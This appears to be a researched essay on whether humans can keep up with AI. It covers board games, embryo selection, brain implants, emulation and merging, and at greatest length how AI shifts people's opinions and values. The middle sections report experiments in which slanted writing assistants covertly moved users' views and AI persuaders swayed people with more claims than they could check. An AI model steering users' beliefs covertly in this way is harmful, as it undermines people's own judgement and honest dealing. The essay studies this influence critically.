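People might keep up better if they could learn from AI. Chess and Go players have had years to try. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using a strong program to grade each one. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo appeared. Players also made more moves that no earlier recorded game contained, and those moves tended to be good.

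So the players did learn something, and they did not simply become more alike. But a program graded their play, so a player who copies the moves that programs rate highly will score well whether or not she understands them. Many professionals now open their games as the programs do, and some miss the older styles. None of them has caught up with the programs. Lee retired in 2019 and described AI as an entity that cannot be defeated.

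In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas directly from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. The researchers searched its internal workings for ideas missing from human games and kept those they could teach to another AI. Four top grandmasters tried puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. All four improved, but the group was small and some of the gain may have come from practice. The method also discards any idea the second AI could not learn, so it doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's skill can't be taught.

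Chess players also tested whether a person and a machine together could stay ahead of a machine alone. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and programs, beating teams that included grandmasters. The former world champion Garry Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with a computer could matter more than a player's strength. Since then programs have improved so much that a person can add little. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, almost every game at the top level is now a draw.

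Experiments in other fields have had similar results. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, and better than either alone when the person was stronger. A likely reason is that people are not good at telling when to overrule a machine that is usually right. The AI systems in those experiments were far less capable than current ones.

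More recent studies come mostly from workplaces, and their results vary widely. He and colleagues found a large gain in output with AI, while an earlier field study they cite found that experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly with it. Both studies compare people who use AI with people who don't. Because neither tests AI working alone, they can't show whether a person still improves on what the AI would have done without them. Kirgis and colleagues did test agents alone, and their results suggest that people can still contribute when a research question has no obvious way to answer it.

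### What gives way first

People lose the ability to match AI's output before they lose other ways of keeping up, and they lose it soonest where a computer can check the answers. Nobody can produce code or proofs as fast as AI unaided, and nobody will without some change to the brain itself. In open-ended research, people can still do things that AI agents cannot, though the evidence for this is a few months old and the field changes within months.

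People can fall behind in this sense without losing much that they value. Human Go players are no longer the best in the world, and their styles may have become less varied, but they play better than they used to. Programs are not allowed in their tournaments, so professionals still compete against other people.

Mathematicians and programmers have no such protection, and understanding is the next thing they are losing, mostly because they lack time and readable explanations. A developer who approves a change without comment could often have understood it with another hour, but for the least readable proofs even extra time might not be enough. Mathematicians may also become less open. Willison (2026) quotes the prominent mathematician Terence Tao as warning that a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Researchers then have a reason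 to stop sharing promising ideas.

Directing has lasted longest, at least formally. People still set most of the aims, and at the software company they could still reject any change they read. But they gave up the time to check, so they can use their authority only on the mistakes they happen to see.

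## Can enhancement or merging with machines close the gap?

Since nobody can produce code or proofs unaided as fast as AI can, some people propose improving the human brain. In September 2026, Nucleus Genomics, an American company that scores embryos, launched a new model for predicting intelligence. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, wrote, "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too." Vance reports in *The Merge* that Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, expects humans and machines to become one. A more distant proposal is to scan a person's brain and run it as software.

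### Choosing and editing embryos

Parents who conceive through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants linked to a trait. Parents can choose to implant the embryo whose scores they like best. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) reports that companies already sell this service and that experts are wary of it.

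According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), Nucleus expects a gap of 14.3 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. But parents who chose at random would usually get a middling embryo, not the worst, so the expected gain from picking the highest-scoring one is only half that, about seven points. With five embryos, the expected gain is about five points.

The gain depends on how much the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos vary and on how many embryos there are to choose from. The best of ten is typically about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, and the best of five about 1.16, so Nucleus's figures imply a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. Exame's *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026) reports that many couples get only two or three viable embryos from a cycle. The best of two is typically 0.56 standard deviations above the average, and the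 best of three 0.85, so even on Nucleus's figures these couples could expect to gain only about 2.6 points with two embryos or 3.9 with three. Going from ten embryos to twenty would add another 1.5 points.

Other estimates are similar or lower. A 2019 study in *Cell* estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with five embryos and 3 with ten. Herasight, a competitor of Nucleus, claims six to nine points, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern used data from 2016 and 2017 to calculate an upper limit of nine points for the best of ten embryos.

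Some of these gains may not be real, because a score can pick up the effects of a family's wealth and education, which siblings share. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* (2019) found that genetic predictions of IQ and school achievement were on average 60% weaker within families than between them. Nucleus says its new score explains about 19% of the differences in ability between siblings, after correcting for the test's unreliability. An advertising watchdog recommended that the company stop implying it can tell which embryo will be the smartest, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The main American body for fertility doctors advises against using polygenic screening in the clinic. The oldest known screened children are a little over five, according to City News Service's *Super babies?*, so nobody can yet check how they turn out as adults.

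Much larger gains are possible in theory. If scientists could grow eggs from ordinary cells, they could breed several generations of embryos in the laboratory and select the best each time. Shulman and Bostrom estimated in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) that ten rounds of selection might raise IQ by up to 130 points. Several companies are working on laboratory-grown eggs, but the research is at an early stage, and nobody knows whether a genetic score that predicts IQ in ordinary people would still work so far outside the normal range.

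Gene editing could add variants that neither parent carries. According to Fanpage.it's *Prima modifica genetica di precisione di due geni in embrioni umani*, a team at Columbia University changed single letters of DNA in two genes in human embryos, without the large deletions that older methods caused. One gene affects cholesterol and the other haemoglobin. The researchers still found some small unwanted changes and consider the technique far from clinical use. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, so changing it much would require hundreds of accurate edits.

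Whatever the method, the child then has to grow up. METR's time horizons for AI agents have been doubling about every four months. At that rate, they would double 60 times in a 20-year human generation, growing by a factor of about a billion billion. This is not a forecast, because nobody knows whether the trend will last even a few more years, and doubling the length of a task is not the same as doubling intelligence. But even if each doubling took two years, the horizons would still grow about a thousandfold over the same 20 years.

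### Linking brains to computers

An implant in an adult avoids that wait. A brain-computer interface records the activity of neurons, and software turns it into commands. Neuralink's device sits in the skull, with fine threads of electrodes running into the part of the brain that controls movement. When a paralysed person tries to move her hand, a cursor moves instead. More than thirty people have had the implant. In November 2026 the company said American regulators had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, which can support an application for approval (Silverman, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

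A brain implant can make an enormous difference to someone who cannot move, but for a healthy office worker it would so far be an expensive substitute for a mouse. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that able-bodied people convey 8 to 10 bits of information per second with a mouse, and that several of Neuralink's participants have exceeded that range. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports that some participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining the movements of ten fingers. These are the company's own figures. With another group's implant, a paralysed person typed 22 words a minute with an error rate of 1.6%, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Many people type faster than that with their hands.

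Better electrodes might not help much. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims more than 200 bits per second for a rival implant, on a benchmark that the company designed. But Paradromics also cites the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister, who estimate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits per second. If they are right, the bottleneck is in the brain, and a faster connection would not help anyone decide faster. The brain handles much more information unconsciously, for example when it coordinates the joints, and an implant could read some of it, but this would be more useful for moving a robotic arm than for checking a proof.

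An implant could also send information into the brain or do some of its work. Nobody has shown that such a device makes healthy people reason better, so there is no measured gain to compare with AI's progress and no good basis for predicting when implants might close the gap.

### Running a brain as software

Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail for a computer to run a working copy of it. An emulation could think as fast as its hardware allowed, unlike a cleverer child or a patient with an implant. At a thousand times human speed, it would do twenty years of thinking in about a week. Emulation therefore has the best chance of matching a machine's speed, but it is also the furthest from working.

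In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what an emulation would need, such as the strength of each connection and how it changes as the animal learns. In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom suggested that human emulation might be feasible by the middle of this century. AI could speed up the research considerably, but an AI capable of that would already be far ahead of the people hoping to catch up with it.

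### What patients with brain implants report

If any of these methods worked, people would still need to know how it affected their values. Choosing an embryo doesn't change any existing person's values, though parents who select for intelligence might accidentally select for other traits too. For implants, the best evidence comes from deep brain stimulation, which sends electrical pulses through electrodes implanted deep in the brain. Because doctors use it as a treatment, mostly for Parkinson's disease, it can only suggest how an implant might affect healthy people.

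Brain stimulation can change a person's tastes in oddly specific ways. *A Case of Musical Preference for Johnny Cash Following Deep Brain Stimulation of the Nucleus Accumbens* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who became devoted to Johnny Cash's music after stimulation began. Nobody had persuaded him to like it, and he had not set out to broaden his taste. When the battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

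Leentjens and colleagues reported a more serious case in the Netherlands in 2004. Stimulation relieved a man's severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic, and his doctors could find no setting that relieved the disease without causing mania. With the device off, he was bedridden but able to make his own decisions, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. Because he made that choice while unstimulated, it is hard to call the change simply a loss, even though he became someone who could no longer manage his own affairs.

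Researchers disagree about how common such changes are. Schüpbach and colleagues (2006), in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson Disease*, followed 29 patients and found that many felt like strangers to themselves after the operation, although they could move much better. Estimates also depend on whom researchers ask. When Lewis and colleagues (2015) interviewed patients a year after surgery, about a fifth reported a change in mood or personality, but more than two fifths of their carers reported one. Patients may miss changes in themselves, or carers may mistake a recovering patient's independence for a new character.

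Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) argue in *Deflating the "DBS Causes Personality Changes" Bubble* that ethicists have built a large debate about deep brain stimulation (DBS) and personality on very little first-hand evidence. Parkinson's disease can change personality, and so can the drugs for it, which doctors often reduce after surgery. Stimulation can change what someone wants, but nobody has a reliable figure for how often. Doctors treating Parkinson's try to avoid such changes, but a company selling implants to raise output would have less reason to avoid a change that made its customers care more about work.

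### Copies that work

An accurate emulation would start with all of a person's values, so emulation may seem the safest of these methods for preserving them. But competition could still change what the population as a whole values, as Shulman (2010) explains in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*.

Suppose a company has an emulation of a good accountant. It can save her at her most alert, run a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The company could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. It could test her loyalty in staged situations or by inspecting the software, and then make any number of copies with the same loyalty. Experience might change a copy's values, but the company can delete it before that happens.

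An accountant who fears deletion would resist all this. Others might accept it, perhaps because they think they would survive as a copy made the night before. In one survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Shulman uses the word "superorganism" for a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Cheap copying would drive wages down to the cost of running the hardware, and even a modest advantage in productivity would then let superorganisms outbid everyone else for computers. People who did not want to live like this would make up a shrinking share of the population, even if no individual changed her mind.

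A country could forbid such practices, but Shulman doubts that it could keep the ban if other countries did not have one. In standard economic models, an economy of emulations could double every few weeks, so a country that allowed them might soon have overwhelming economic and military power. He also thinks copies with stable, known motives could enforce treaties between countries that distrust each other, including one to limit this competition. He suggests choosing and testing the first emulations carefully for benevolence, because their descendants might decide what comes later.

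In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes the resulting society in detail. Most emulations, or ems, are copies of a few hundred unusually productive people. They typically run about a thousand times faster than a human brain, work most of the time and earn barely enough to keep running. Ordinary humans can no longer earn wages, so they live off their investments. Hanson does not think this would be a terrible world, because he expects ems to remain recognisably human, with friends and pride in their work, and to find their lives worth living.

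Both pictures depend on emulations being the cheapest workers available. So far, AI has advanced with little help from brain scans. If that continues, companies may never have much reason to hire an emulated accountant, and emulation would preserve her values without making her competitive.

### The case for merging

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers thinks that humans in a world with far more intelligent machines could die out, live in isolation, live as inferiors, or become superintelligent themselves. He finds the last option the most attractive. To match the machines in the long run, people would probably have to leave their biological brains behind. He suggests doing this gradually, replacing a small part at a time while the person stays conscious. An artificial mind that grew out of a human one would at least start with human values.

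In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2005) uses as an example the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. On this theory, people might already have values that they are not intelligent enough to appreciate, and enhancement would help them realise those values. Bostrom adds that gaining abilities need not end the person who gains them. Education can transform someone's intellectual life without anyone thinking that the original person has ceased to exist.

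This is a good reply to anyone who thinks all enhancement betrays human values. But Bostrom wants people to explore enhancement carefully and in small steps, and a race leaves little time for that. Small steps also carry a risk. Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, imagines someone who has a bad day and edits her brain to feel slightly happier all the time. Permanent bliss then seems less unappealing, so she makes another small edit. Each edit seems reasonable to her at the time, but by the end she may want nothing except to stay as she is.

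### The slow part of a merged mind

Even if merging left a person's values unchanged at first, competition would put pressure on whatever remained slow. Suppose the historian who lost ground to faster rivals gets an implant that connects her to an AI. An article used to take her 100 days. The AI now does 90 days' worth of work almost instantly, but she still spends ten days weighing the evidence and deciding what she thinks. She works ten times as fast as before, and improving the AI further can't make her any faster. A rival who spends only one day thinking works a hundred times as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a job always takes as long as before, the whole job can never go more than 1/f times as fast.

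As the machine does more of the thinking, a merged agent competes well only to the extent that its human part stops slowing it down. The historian's ten days are worth keeping if they make her article better than her rival's. People probably still improve on what AI would produce alone in open-ended research, but they hardly do in correspondence chess any more. Once the human part adds nothing that readers or funders want, the historian has to shorten her ten days or fall behind. Sotala retells Bostrom's extreme version of this process, in which people hand one mental task after another to outside programs until no conscious thought is left.

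A defender of merging can answer that goals may stay fixed while the means improve. A doctor who learns statistics to cure a disease still wants the same cure. Choosing a goal also takes much less time than pursuing it, so a doctor who decided once a year what her AI should work on would lose almost no speed. This answer seems right for a goal like hers, because she can say in advance what she wants and can tell whether patients recover.

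It works less well for the historian, who wanted to understand the past and not just have a correct account of it. The AI could plausibly count as part of her, and its understanding as hers, if it had grown out of her own mind, as Chalmers proposes, but not if a company had trained it and could update it overnight. Many of her values also show only in small decisions, such as whether to trust a hostile witness or name a living family in an old scandal. She can't settle all of these once a year, and if the AI settles them, its priorities determine what kind of historian she is.

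In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggests that if people need brain surgery just to survive a threat from their own technology, they have probably made a mistake somewhere earlier. His objection applies to workers who have the operation because they would otherwise lose their jobs, and who would have to keep upgrading for as long as the machines improved. It does not apply to a paralysed patient, or to someone who wants a better memory for its own sake. The historian could get most of the same speed from an AI on her desk that she could switch off.

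## Does relying on AI to think change what people value?

A historian who works with an AI reads its summaries, accepts some of its sentences and may ask it which of two witnesses deserves her sympathy. Experiments show that this kind of use can change people's opinions within minutes. Nobody has yet followed people long enough to learn whether it also changes what they care about for its own sake.

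### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others saw suggested sentences from GPT-3, an early language model, and could accept them by pressing a key. The researchers had set the model to praise social media for some of these participants and criticise it for others, without telling them.

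People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a later survey, 45% of people who had the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. Attitudes shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, effects that researchers usually call small.

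Haste explains only part of the effect on what people wrote. They composed 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and even those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences tended to favor the model's position. Among people whose assistant's suggestions contradicted their views, only 30% said the suggestions were unbalanced. The researchers did not ask for people's opinions before the writing. They surveyed them soon afterward, so nobody knows how long the shift lasted.

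Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues dealt with the second problem in two later experiments with 2,582 people, published in 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those with a slanted assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect.

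In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, felons' voting rights, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People with an assistant moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's, while people without one did not move. Telling people about the assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Again, the researchers measured only short-term effects.

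They don't know why writing has this effect. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, or may work out what they think by looking at what they wrote. If the second explanation is right, people who let an AI write for them could mistake the opinions in its text for their own. People often leave that text unchanged. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) asked 1,501 British adults for their views on political questions, had an AI write a paragraph expressing each view, and invited participants to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the paragraphs, and mostly lightly. The figure stayed below 30% even when the AI was given only a rating from 0 to 100 and had to make up the person's reasons. Survey participants have little at stake, though, and might be more careful with a letter to a newspaper.

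Jakesch and Williams-Ceci gave their assistants a strong slant to test how much influence a slanted assistant can have. An ordinary assistant may have much less influence.

### Arguing with a faster partner

AI can also try to persuade people openly, in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

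The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for cash prizes. They moved people 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further still. In a later experiment, the AI moved people 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group.

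The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. It wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had spent two four-hour sessions practising against it and studying their own transcripts. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. The more claims a persuader made, the more people's views shifted, and the total number of claims predicted this effect better than the number of accurate ones.

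This is a small example of failing to keep pace. Nobody can check 37 claims in 15 minutes, and people's suspicion that a partner had lied or made things up was nearly unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. The data can't show why the number of claims matters. People may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to include one that persuades them.

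The AI also affected how much people gave to charity. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

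Most of the effect had disappeared by September 2026, when the researchers contacted everyone again and 2,782 people re-rated the proposals, typically ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

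### From opinions to values

People can change their opinions without changing their values. Suppose a voter supports rent controls because she cares about poor tenants. An AI convinces her that rent controls reduce the supply of housing, and she changes her mind. Whether or not the AI was right, she still cares about poor tenants. Many of the people persuaded in Hackenburg's experiments may have changed their minds in this way, since the AI worked mainly by supplying information. The experiments on writing assistants also don't show whether values changed, because they measured opinions about policies and social media, not what people valued for its own sake.

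The case for a lasting effect on values therefore rests on inference. A single conversation of about 14 minutes left an effect of 1.9 points, and many people now talk to AI every day. If such effects add up, years of use could change a person a great deal. But a second conversation might only renew the effect of the first, or a different AI might push the other way. None of these experiments tested repeated exposure over months. They also differed from ordinary life, where people are rarely paid to spend a quarter of an hour with someone who is trying to change their minds.

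### Asking AI what is right

Some people ask AI for moral guidance directly. *Who's in Charge?* used an AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Among other things, it measured the potential for "value judgement distortion", in which a person hands moral judgements to the AI, so that the AI's values could override her own. In mild cases the user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion but keeps the final say. In moderate cases the user regularly relies on the AI to judge right and wrong, and in severe cases the user hands over moral judgement systematically.

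Anthropic, which published the study, puts the rates at about 1 conversation in 70 for mild cases, 1 in 210 for moderate ones and 1 in 2,100 for severe ones. Moderate and severe cases together make up about half a percent of conversations, so a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have roughly half a million such cases daily if its users behaved as Claude's do. The AI mostly judged other people, for instance calling a partner toxic or manipulative and telling the user to leave. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts ("am I wrong?") and rarely argued with them.

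In the main sample, the researchers found no conversation in which a user's value judgements had demonstrably moved away from her own values. This is weak reassurance, because they could detect such a change only if the user came to regret it and said so in the same conversation, and someone whose values had changed might not regret it. They did find people who sent messages Claude had written for them and then felt that the words were not theirs, with some writing "It wasn't me".

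Users seem to like being told what to think, at least at the time. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. Approval was below average where users had visibly acted on the advice against their own values or adopted judgements that were not theirs. The share of worrying conversations in this set also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the cause is unclear because people who rate conversations are unusual and may have changed over that year.

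An AI company that trained its models only to please users might therefore make the problem worse. The researchers tested this with one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible answers during training. Choosing the answers it scored highest made little difference to how often answers took over a user's judgement.

An AI that mostly agrees with people could also affect their values by leaving them unexamined. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied about 308,000 conversations in which older Claude models had expressed values. The models strongly supported the user's own values in 28.2% of them, reframed those values in 6.6% by acknowledging them while adding another perspective, and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. Users often need support, but the employer who gave up his prejudice after several evenings of argument needed an AI that would disagree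 with him.

### Sounding alike

Even if AI changes no individual very much, it could make people more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write very short stories, some with ideas from an AI. Readers thought the stories with AI ideas were better written and more enjoyable, but those stories also resembled one another more. Each writer therefore had a reason to accept help that reduced the variety available to readers as a group.

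The experiment measured people's stories, not their convictions, and they may have gone back to their own ideas the next day. A loss of variety matters more for values if many people use an assistant with the same slant, because their small shifts would add up instead of cancelling out. Mor Naaman, who worked on both sets of writing experiments, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania may be enough to flip an American election.

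### How beliefs could lock in

AI models also learn from the people they influence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this creates a loop that can fix a whole population's beliefs in place, including false ones, and presents a mathematical model of how this would happen.

Suppose 100 users of one AI are all trying to estimate the same number. In each round, every user makes her own new observation, with some random error, and tells the AI what she believes and how sure she is. The AI pools all these beliefs and reports the result, which each user combines with her own observations. She mistakenly treats the report as independent evidence, although it includes her own earlier belief, so she counts that belief twice. In the next round, she tells the AI her new belief with inflated confidence, and the AI pools it with everyone else's and reports the result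 back to her.

What happens next depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 0.2 means counting someone's confidence at a fifth of what they claim. If N is the number of users plus the AI, then each time old beliefs travel from the users to the AI and back, their strength changes by a factor of

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

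With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the factor is 0.25, so the echo of old beliefs fades and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. With both weights at 0.2, the factor is 4, so the echo becomes four times as strong on every trip. New observations arrive at a steady rate and cannot catch up, and the users grow ever more certain of a number that depends on the random errors in their early observations. Qiu and colleagues prove that when the factor is above one, which for 100 users happens once both weights exceed 0.1, the group's estimate will almost certainly never settle on the truth.

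Some evidence supports individual links in the loop. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, saw a biased AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. But the full loop also requires that the AI learn mainly from its users, and that users don't realise this. Models also learn from sources that don't depend on users' opinions, such as mathematics problems with checkable answers, and people check facts elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues note that people give each member's opinion less weight as a group grows, so a model with millions of users would not automatically pass the threshold. Moral beliefs may be more exposed than factual ones, since outside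 observations that would correct them are harder to find.

To see whether the same thing could happen in ordinary language, the researchers used a small language model to simulate 100 people. Each simulated person held a view on a disputed question, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had learned its views from the group. On all four questions, the group's views converged near one extreme. This shows that the feedback loop can occur with views expressed in words as well as numbers, but real people, who also have jobs, friends and newspapers, might not follow an authority so readily.

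The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the users' messages were when they touched on morality, politics or religion. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards all three times they could examine OpenAI replacing a model with a newer version trained on more recent data.

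This fits the hypothesis, but other explanations are possible. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six of their measures suggested a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. They call their evidence early and don't know why the drops occurred. They also measured what people wrote to a chatbot, so someone who used to ask it about religion and now asks only about tax may be just as religious as before.

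### Losing the skill to judge

People who let an AI do their thinking also get less practice. The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that could become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared 1,443 examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI that highlights suspicious tissue. In the three months before, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, when doctors were using the AI for other patients, the rate was 22.4%. The study was not randomized, so differences between patients or a heavier workload might explain part of the drop.

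The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students to practice mathematics with or without AI. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on an exam where they couldn't use it. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

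Losing a skill often does no real harm. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The paper considers the loss disempowering only when a person needs the skill to see the world accurately, sense what matters to her, or act on it.

An insurance manager who believes she owes each refused customer a good reason has to be able to judge whether a reason is good. Suppose she approves AI-written refusals for three years without reading the claims. She still holds her belief, but she can no longer tell whether damage described as old really was old. If the AI's reasons get worse, she will keep sending them out and think she is meeting her obligation. It is also easier to argue her out of her belief. A consultant might tell her that explanations only prolong disputes and make customers unhappier. She can no longer answer, as she could have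 three years earlier, with a dozen cases where a clear explanation ended a dispute, so she has to take his word for it or refuse to listen.

Her values could weaken in this way without anyone trying to change them. But the evidence for this argument comes from spotting growths on a screen and solving equations, which are quite different from judging a moral argument. No controlled study has shown that relying on AI makes people worse at judging moral arguments.

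### Getting help without handing over the judgement

AI can also help people think about contested questions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system that mediates between people who disagree. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote their opinion on a political question. The AI drafted a statement that it predicted the group would accept, then revised it after the members criticised it. Across experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

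Less division is welcome if it comes from people understanding one another better, but homogenisation would also reduce division. The procedure has a safeguard that the writing assistants lacked, since everyone states an opinion before seeing the AI's text and can object to it. But this safeguard depends on people being willing to object, and the British writers left most AI paragraphs unchanged.

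Persuasion by AI can leave people better informed, too. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI that argued against it with specific facts. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. The same ability could spread false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Listeners could hardly tell the difference, so they depended on whoever had built and instructed the model for accurate information.

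As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help, so that he knows the initial idea is his. Nobody has tested whether this protects people's opinions, but it would at least give them something to compare the AI's answer with. It takes a few minutes each time, and a professor can spare those more easily than the historian, whose rivals start with the AI's draft.

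## Does competition select against what people value?

Writing down her own thoughts before consulting an AI would take the historian only a few minutes a day. Under competition, even a small loss of time can matter if it continues long enough, because rivals who skip this step can use the time they save to get further ahead. According to the selection argument, this happens with anything people value that doesn't help them grow or win. Those who care less about it outcompete those who care more, until hardly anyone cares about it, even if nobody changes their mind.

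### Gardeners and growers

Suppose two groups of people own companies and pass on both their wealth and their way of life to their successors. The growers reinvest everything. The gardeners spend a fraction c of their resources on gardens, which they love and which earn nothing, and reinvest the rest. If fully reinvested resources grow at a rate r, the growers' resources grow at r and the gardeners' at r × (1 − c). After t years, the ratio of the growers' resources to the gardeners' has multiplied by

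e^(r × c × t),

where e is about 2.718.

Suppose the gardeners start with 99% of all resources and spend 5% on gardens. For the growers to reach 99%, the ratio of their resources to the gardeners' has to rise from 1/99 to 99, a 9,801-fold change. If r is 0.03 a year, roughly the growth rate of today's world economy, this takes more than 6,000 years. If r is 0.3, the growers' resources double about every two years and four months, and it takes about 613 years. If r is 3, they double every twelve weeks, and it takes about 61 years. Spending 5% on gardens could therefore matter within one lifetime if growth became fast enough, even though it would matter little over the whole of recorded history at today's rate.

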